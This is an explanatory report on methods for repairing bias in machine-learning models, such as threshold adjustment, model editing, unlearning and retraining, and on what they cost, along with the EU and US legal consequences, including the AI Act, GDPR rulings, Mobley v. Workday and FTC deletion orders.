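*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on standard datasets, each with four types of model. The table shows some of the results for differences between men and women. The Adult dataset is used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the Compas dataset to predict who won't reoffend. The selection gap is the difference in how often men and women get the favourable prediction. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually had the favourable outcome.

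| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: selection gap | Adult: opportunity gap | Compas: accuracy | Compas: selection gap | Compas: opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Correlation tuning (changes the data) | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
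| Changing borderline decisions | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict people's sex from the main model's predictions, and the main model learns to make this difficult. On Adult, this nearly closed the selection gap but more than doubled the opportunity gap. A team that measured only the selection gap would have ranked it second among the repairs in the table. On Compas, it widened both gaps. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for such methods, stating what kind of fairness each aims for and whether it guarantees that result.

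Li and colleagues also had language models make the same predictions, with examples in the prompt chosen to reduce bias. The ordinary models were fairer and more accurate on average, and using GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change this. Earlier studies that reported better results for language models had tested them on equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from a balanced test like this to one with realistic proportions, the average selection gap more than doubled. Buyers should therefore ask what mix of people a supplier used to test a repair.

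A gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group gains, the advantaged group loses, or both. Chen and colleagues usually found both. Across all methods and tasks, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64 percent of cases, and the advantaged group's fell significantly in 52 percent. Earlier studies of image and language models had found a worse result, levelling down, in which performance fell for the advantaged group without improving for anyone else.

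Applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group kept most of the benefit without taking anything from the advantaged group. It raised the overall selection rate by just 1 percentage point more than applying the method to everyone did. A bank that can make a few more loans could do this, but a university with a fixed number of places could not.

Repairs also often do little. The FairMask method made no significant difference to the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 17 of the 32 tasks. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites earlier work by Hort and colleagues, who also found such methods ineffective in many cases.

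### Does fairness cost accuracy?

In principle, a fairness constraint can't improve on the most accurate model possible, because it only rules models out. But developers rarely have that model, so they have to measure how much accuracy, if any, the constraint loses in practice.

In the largest test, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task. They suspected that earlier comparisons had put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage. Researchers had often required it to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing other methods a small gap, and had paired those methods with better underlying models.

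To correct for this, they used a step called unprocessing, which resets a model's group thresholds to get the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They did this to every model, including those trained for fairness, to see how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes. On each of the five census tasks, this single model matched or beat the 1,000 models trained for that task at every size of gap.

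The result contradicts the common view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that methods acting during training usually give the best balance of fairness and accuracy. It also seems to conflict with the table above, where equalising the odds lowered accuracy on Compas by 3.7 points, but Li and colleagues used a version that changes finished yes-or-no predictions to align the error rates, much like the practice Cruz and Hardt criticise. Cruz and Hardt also refused to use Compas because other researchers had found serious faults in how its data were collected. Their conclusion covers only equal error rates and data in tables, not text or images.

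Other results suggest that the loss in accuracy is often small or absent. On Compas, correlation tuning cut the selection gap by more than three quarters while accuracy rose by half a point. On three of Cruz and Hardt's five tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may have an advantage because they use more computing power.

How much a repair seems to reduce performance also depends on the measure. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75 percent accurate but finds no high earners. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that several repairs on artificial data based on Adult lowered accuracy but helped models find more high earners. Most of the apparent loss disappeared when the researchers used the F1 score, which balances finding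 high earners against raising false alarms.

If prejudiced recruiters supplied the labels, a fairer model can look less accurate even though it picks better employees. But the labels in the credit-score study recorded whether people had paid their debts, so the lost profit was probably real.

#### Searching for a fairer model that is just as accurate

Since equally accurate models can make different mistakes, a team can train many and choose the fairest of the accurate ones. Cruz and Hardt in effect ran such a search. For each task, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods with randomly chosen settings, and the resulting models varied widely in both fairness and accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each group did at least as well as the search, but a search is still useful to a company that isn't allowed to treat groups differently when making decisions.

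If a team tries 1,000 models on the same 500 minority applicants and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by chance. The team should measure the gap again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

### Editing a model

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to change one tendency without changing the rest. Karvonen and Marks's edit for hiring decisions had modest side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 percent for two models and by 1 to 3.7 percent for the Gemma 3 models. In situations that were already unbiased, overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. A cruder edit, which deleted the directions for race and gender instead of moving them to a midpoint, left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

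Another method, the task vector, changes the parameters themselves. Developers train a copy of the model to be biased, then subtract the resulting change in parameters from the original parameters θ, which gives θ − (θ_biased − θ). Xu and colleagues found that this raised an older DeepSeek chat model's score on BBQ from 53.9 to 93.9, but lowered Qwen3's from 50.3 to 47.3.

Edits aimed at one bias can worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes tests of four methods for reducing bias about gender, race, religion and profession in ten language models. Reducing one type of bias often changed the others, sometimes for the worse, and could make the models less coherent. These side effects were milder in larger models. The tests used short sentences, so it is hard to say how much the side effects would matter in a real product.

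### Unlearning a record and unlearning a bias

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Exact unlearning produces a model that could just as well have come from training without those data. The simplest method is to delete the records and retrain. Another method, which Bourtoule and colleagues described in 2021, needs less computation. It splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. If the bank has 10,000 records in 20 parts, deleting one person's record means retraining one model on about 500 records. But if only 100 of the 10,000 records come from a minority, each model trains on about five of them, which may be too few to learn anything useful about the group.

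Approximate unlearning skips the retraining. Engineers estimate how the records affected the model's parameters and adjust them to cancel that effect. This is much faster, and often the only practical choice for a large model, but the data may leave traces, and it is hard to prove that none remain.

Both kinds aim to reproduce the model that would have existed without the record. Correcting a bias usually has no such clear target, because a bias comes from a pattern across many records. Suppose the bank wants its model to unlearn the staff's prejudice against group B. Deleting one unjust refusal changes almost nothing. If the bank deletes all 250 refusals, the model will learn that everyone in group B gets a loan, and if it deletes all of the group's records, the model will have no data on the group. The bank needs a record of which refusals were unjust, which deletion can't provide.

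Deleting people's data at their request can even add to a bias. If more people from a small group ask a company to erase their data, the model will have fewer examples of that group.

### Retraining and new labels

Retraining only the last layer takes fairly little computation, because the rest of the network stays fixed. It works if the fixed part already represents what the task needs and the last layer only gives too much weight to the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this in 2022 with image models that recognised birds partly by their backgrounds. Retraining the last layer on pictures where bird and background were unrelated did as well as methods that need much more computation. The same repair did not remove the yellow-square fault that Salman and colleagues studied.

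Full retraining with better data can bring large improvements. The companies tested in *Gender Shades* later released new versions of their face analysis programs. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM and from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft. The companies didn't publish what the work cost, and the lower error rates aren't evidence that they had to rebuild everything.

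If the label is the problem, as in the hospital algorithm, the team has to change it before retraining. It can do this only if someone has already recorded data on a better outcome measure, or if it can afford to collect that data. Sometimes it is easier to change the system's purpose, for example by using a risk score to offer help rather than to impose a penalty.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known system that a company abandoned after finding bias. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from an October 2018 Reuters article by Jeffrey Dastin, who spoke to five people familiar with the project.

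In 2014, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate the search for job candidates. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years. Most of those résumés came from men. The models gave little weight to skills that nearly all applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

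By 2015, Amazon had realised that its résumé-rating tool wasn't treating men and women equally for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to these terms, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By early 2017, executives had lost hope in the project and Amazon had disbanded the team.

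Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company kept a much reduced version for simple chores such as removing duplicate profiles. A new team in Edinburgh later made another attempt with a focus on diversity.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. A company has little reason to pay for a fair version of a tool that doesn't work, so the case doesn't prove that bias can't be repaired, though people often tell it that way. The article also didn't mention any attempt to train the models on something other than old résumés, such as how well employees later performed. The case does show why neutralising individual words is a weak repair when thousands of other words carry the same information.

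### Are minor changes usually too little?

Most of the evidence on models that score people from tables of data contradicts Bogner and colleagues' claim that minor changes to data or software usually can't resolve ethical faults. When the fault is a gap in error rates, the labels are sound and the team knows everyone's group, changing the thresholds can work as well as any method researchers have tested. If the law or missing data rules that out, the team may have to retrain the model, but retraining a model of this size is routine and needn't involve restructuring anything.

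Their claim fits language models better. Instructions are easy to add and sometimes remove most of the bias in a test, but they have failed under realistic conditions. The small edit in the hiring experiments worked, but it covered only two attributes in one kind of decision, while a general-purpose model has many uses.

A shallow repair is not enough when the label measures the wrong thing, when the data contain almost no information about a group, or when nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Nobody knows how common these faults are compared with those a shallow repair can fix, because researchers test repairs on a few familiar datasets that already record groups and outcomes, and journalists write about the worst failures.

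### What repairs cost

Computing time is the easiest part of a repair to measure. Cruz and Hardt found that the method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long as ordinary training. That hardly matters for a lending model that trains in a few minutes, but it matters a great deal for a large language model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which explains why developers prefer to correct such models in post-training.

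Staff time probably costs more than computing in most other cases, but there seem to be no published figures for it. In *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024), 22 professionals from four AI projects described how they deal with bias after release. They collect more varied data, retrain and audit the model, and explain the problem to users, which one of them called "much more of a crisis management situation". One team had found that its model recognised actions only when white people performed them. The study doesn't report how much staff time or money any of these repairs took.

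Relabelling also has no reliable cost estimate. The hospital algorithm's repair relied on free work and existing health records, so it doesn't show what relabelling would cost elsewhere. A company without such records might have to pay experts to review thousands of cases or wait years for outcomes.

Checking a repaired system adds to the cost. Huang and colleagues write that calculating fairness measures on large amounts of live data is expensive, so teams may fall back on rough approximations that miss problems. Updating thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone. A lender may also have to show that no other fairness measure would detect discrimination better without harming its business. Huang and colleagues describe all of this as costly but give no amounts.

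The largest known sums are for compensation. The Dutch government's €1.7 billion in payments to parents is far more than retraining its scorecard could plausibly cost, although the algorithm caused only part of the harm. For Amazon's tool, the public record gives only a rough idea of scale, about a dozen people and up to three years of work.

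## Legal consequences in Europe and the United States

A company that leaves a biased model in use may face fines and lawsuits as well as the cost of repair. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require many developers to check for bias before release, and data protection law already gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI and relies mainly on older laws against discrimination. Private plaintiffs can still use these laws, although the federal government has stopped enforcing an important part of them.

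### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on providers, the organisations that develop a system and sell it or use it under their own name. Deployers, which use a system in their work, have fewer duties. A bank that trains and uses its own lending model is both. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. AI can also be high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

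Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the duties as amended in July 2026. Most of these duties address the kinds of fault described in earlier sections.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Example of a fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | A lending model that passes because nobody compares groups |
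| Data governance | Use sufficiently representative data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for and correct likely biases | Medical spending as a proxy for medical need |
| Documentation and records | Describe the system before release, keep the description up to date, and make the system log events automatically | The undocumented early versions of the Dutch risk model |
| Human oversight | Enable staff to interpret results, override them and guard against relying on them too much | Dutch benefits staff who couldn't see why a case had a high score |
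| Accuracy | Reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Patrols that produce the crime records used to plan more patrols |

The act leaves providers a lot of discretion. It doesn't name a fairness criterion or set a maximum gap between groups, and it requires providers to report how a system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate". For most uses in Annex III, providers also check their own compliance, without an outside inspector. But they have to choose their metrics before testing, so they can't pick whichever one makes the finished model look fair.

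Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum period for logs is six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to explain why its software rejected somebody a year ago. Deployers that are public bodies, or banks that score people's credit, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, sets out the fines for breaching the duties for high-risk AI systems. They can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

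When setting a fine, regulators must consider how many people the breach affected, whether the company reported it, and what it did to limit the harm. A company that finds and corrects its own fault may therefore get a smaller fine. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its public authorities, so an agency like the Dutch benefits office may face no fine.

### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

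The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts differ on the amendment's dates. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

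The AI Act's high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and is not arguing that the EU should have kept the earlier date.

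The delay also lengthens an exemption for existing systems. The high-risk duties cover a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, a company that lawfully released one unit of a system before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. After a significant design change, all the duties apply, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

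This exemption could discourage deep repairs, such as the retraining needed when a model's label was badly chosen. Suppose the bank starts using its lending model in October 2027 and discovers a year later that the model is biased. If the bank leaves the model alone, it can avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. A new approval threshold probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but retraining the model on a different label might, and the bank would then have to pay for both the repair and full compliance.

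It is unclear exactly which changes count as significant. The original act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the first conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Older systems have never had a conformity assessment, so the definition fits them badly. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on this. The exemption offers no protection from discrimination or data protection law, and it may matter little to a company that plans to redesign its model soon.

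Under the rules, later changes to a new self-learning system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the first conformity assessment. A provider that expects to correct its model regularly therefore has a reason to describe those corrections in the assessment, before release.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly told customers not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply models or other components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to provide the necessary information. Such an agreement could help a bank that builds on another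 company's language model and can't find out how the developer trained it.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A company that wants to compare how its model treats ethnic groups therefore needs a specific legal basis for using data on ethnic origin.

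The comparison in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* shows that the original act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but does not require these additional users to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems can use the permission now, before their duty to look for bias begins.

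The permission applies only if the company shows that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, wouldn't be good enough. The company must also limit access to the data, keep them secure, and record why it needed them. It can't pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to allow the use of sensitive data in bias testing only where strictly necessary, as National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that limit. The conditions protect people from misuse but make it harder to repeat a test. Once a bank has corrected its model and deleted the ethnic data, it can't use that data to check whether the bias returns after the next update. The ban on sharing the data could also make outside audits difficult.

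### Automated decisions and explanations

The GDPR already applies to many of the decisions the AI Act will cover. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Fines for serious breaches of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

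The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling makes it harder for the developer of a score to leave responsibility with its customers. It also weakens the defence of a bank whose loan officer routinely confirms a model's recommendations, because the recommendation itself may count as the decision.

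In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how Dun & Bradstreet had used her personal data to reach the result. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

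The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A company needs good records to give such an explanation, so missing records can become a legal problem.

An individual explanation may still fail to reveal discrimination. A bank can truthfully tell a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €3,000 more, but that doesn't show whether it wrongly refuses more women than men. To find out, she needs figures for both groups. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason, but someone has to detect the pattern first.

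### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main ways to prove discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A hiring program that rejects every applicant over 55 is a clear case. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it.

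The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, in 1991. A case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a difference between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
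3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a screening tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in 1978 U.S. federal guidelines, a ratio below 80 percent suggests a disparate impact, though it doesn't settle the case. The employer then has to show that the tool identifies people who can do the job. Even if it does, the plaintiff can point to an equally accurate model that advances more women. A developer that tests several equally accurate models and ignores the fairer ones may therefore be creating evidence against its customers.

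Other laws cover age, disability, housing and credit, with somewhat different tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, even when they use a complicated model.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC's guidance on how to assess the effects of hiring algorithms had also disappeared.

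Other agencies followed. The EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to rewrite its main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on the grounds that the act doesn't cover disparate impact.

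An executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII expressly covers disparate impact, so workers can still sue under it even if the EEOC doesn't help them. Borrowers have a weaker basis for such claims, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less explicit and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. The act also protects lenders that follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official rules in good faith, so a change in those rules can affect private lawsuits too.

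Federal enforcement still matters because few rejected applicants can investigate an algorithm themselves. They usually don't know how the company treated other applicants, and expert analysis is expensive. When an agency stops looking for disparate impact, the legal duty may remain, but it becomes less likely that anyone will prove a breach.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. According to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its systems and been rejected every time. Three other plaintiffs later joined him. They allege discrimination based on race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part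 Workday’s Motion*.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software can discriminate through proxies. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* gives three examples: employment gaps may reflect a disability, years of experience reveal age, and a person's college may correlate with race. These mechanisms are plausible, but the court hasn't established that the software used any of them to reject people.

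Workday argued that it wasn't the employer, so the plaintiffs had to show that discrimination law applied to it. The court rejected their claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers if they had given it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants. If this view prevails, a developer could be directly liable for what its software does in other companies' hiring.

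In the case against Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims, as *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. The question common to their claims is whether Workday's recommendation system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

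Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to refuse to notify them. In a statement quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026), Workday called the ruling preliminary and said it relied on "allegations, not evidence". In December 2025, the court approved a plan to notify applicants and ordered Workday to produce its customer list, according to Integral Recruiting.

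Workday next argued that the federal law on age discrimination protects employees but not applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view. HR Dive reports that Workday also relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. *Loper Bright* could also help plaintiffs in other cases, because courts needn't defer to an agency that now interprets a law as not covering disparate impact.

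In its latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, the court declined to dismiss the central claims. It has not yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone. The plaintiffs still have to prove a difference in outcomes, and Workday can then try to justify it.

### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the broadest state law on discrimination by AI, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme, complete regular impact assessments and report discrimination to the state attorney general. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* describes how the state postponed the law from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a challenge in federal court.

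In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) and Lowenstein Sandler date the signing to 14 May, while Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* gives 20 May. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

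The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the general duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, but keeps requirements on information and review. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about intended and harmful uses, known limitations, the categories of training data and important updates. Notice of updates could prevent the problem described earlier, in which one team corrects a score and another goes on using an old threshold.

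Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in Denver because its model gave her a score of 0.68. Under the new law:

- The bank must have told her beforehand, for example in a prominent public notice, that it uses such technology.
- Within 30 days of the refusal, it must explain the decision and the model's role in plain language, and tell her how to request the model's name, its version number and the types of data it used.
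- She can correct a wrong income figure, but the law gives her no right to correct the score.
- She can ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the decision, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

The bank can meet the notice rules with the notices federal credit law already requires, provided they contain the same information. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. Developers and deployers must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

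These duties should make individual errors easier to correct, but they don't require anyone to compare groups, so a company could send every notice on time and still use a biased model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get a chance to correct violations first. Rejected applicants can't sue under it, though they may still have claims under other discrimination laws.

### Other state rules and settlements

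Several states have kept or strengthened disparate impact rules as the federal government has withdrawn. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in a discrimination case. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules covering employment, housing and credit.

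Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. By contrast, Texas's AI law prohibits discrimination only if a developer or deployer intends it, and disparate impact alone isn't enough to show intent.

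The federal government may challenge some of these rules. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws and criticised Colorado's original act by name. The order doesn't cancel state laws, so companies have to follow them until a court or Congress intervenes.

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. No court ruled on the allegations, but the settlement required Earnest to set up regular fair lending tests and internal controls.

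iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a case brought by the EEOC. Its software allegedly automatically rejected female job applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. The alleged discrimination was disparate treatment through an explicit rule, so the case offers little guidance on models whose bias comes from patterns in data.

### Orders to delete a model

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model, usually because of how the company obtained or used the training data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used such orders to stop companies from benefiting from data they shouldn't have used. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep selling the model trained on it.

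| Company and year | What the FTC alleged or found | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about the data it collected | The data and algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | The photos and face recognition models developed with users' images |
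| WW International, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without parental consent | The data and algorithms derived from them |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Its education platform collected children's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractors had improper access to private videos, and the company used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and other products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
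| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Shoppers' images and algorithms derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to protect privacy | The data and algorithms derived from them |

Rite Aid is the only case in the table where bias was an important part of the complaint. The FTC alleged that false matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid hadn't taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy or prevent harm. The FTC ordered the deletions and banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years. The complaint also covered poor images, untrained staff and weak oversight, so the case shows that biased results can contribute to a deletion order, but not that bias alone would lead to one.

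The FTC was more lenient with IntelliVision in December 2024. The company had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support this claim. The settlement prohibited unsupported claims but didn't require the company to delete the model.

Deletion is a severe penalty for a company that has spent years developing a model, and poorly suited to most ethics debt. A lender may have obtained its data lawfully and still have trained a biased model. Deleting that model would stop it from wrongly refusing loans, but the lender could train another on the same records and get the same result. Most of these companies also agreed to their orders in settlements, so judges didn't have to decide how far the FTC's power extends when a company resists.

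### When a repair is itself unlawful

Some of the technically simplest repairs treat people differently because of a protected attribute, which discrimination law generally prohibits. In the United States, Title VII has explicitly banned employers since 1991 from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't use the group thresholds described earlier to equalise men's and women's chances on such a test.

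US lending law has no identical ban on separate cut-offs, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits treating applicants differently on protected grounds. A bank that uses a cut-off of 0.60 for minority applicants and 0.70 for everyone else would probably break it, unless a narrow exception applied. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally can't ask about race or sex, so many lack the information to set separate cut-offs.

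The timing of a repair can also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The court left employers free to consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. By analogy, a company is probably safer correcting a model before release than cancelling its results after people have succeeded under it.

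Repairs that use group data only during training are harder to classify. Developers who reweight records or constrain training can produce a model that never receives an applicant's race or sex, but they have still used those attributes to change it. Some legal scholars, including Pauline Kim, argue that removing an unfair disadvantage in this way needn't count as discrimination. Courts have said little about such methods, and a person who loses a loan because of the change could still object. In 2025 the US Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups face no higher standard of proof in job discrimination cases.

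The safest repairs improve the model for reasons that apply to everyone. A hospital that trains its model to predict health instead of spending measures medical need more accurately, regardless of a patient's race. A lender can drop a feature that adds little accuracy, or choose the fairer of two equally accurate models and apply it to all applicants. These repairs may affect groups differently, but nobody's result depends directly on group membership.

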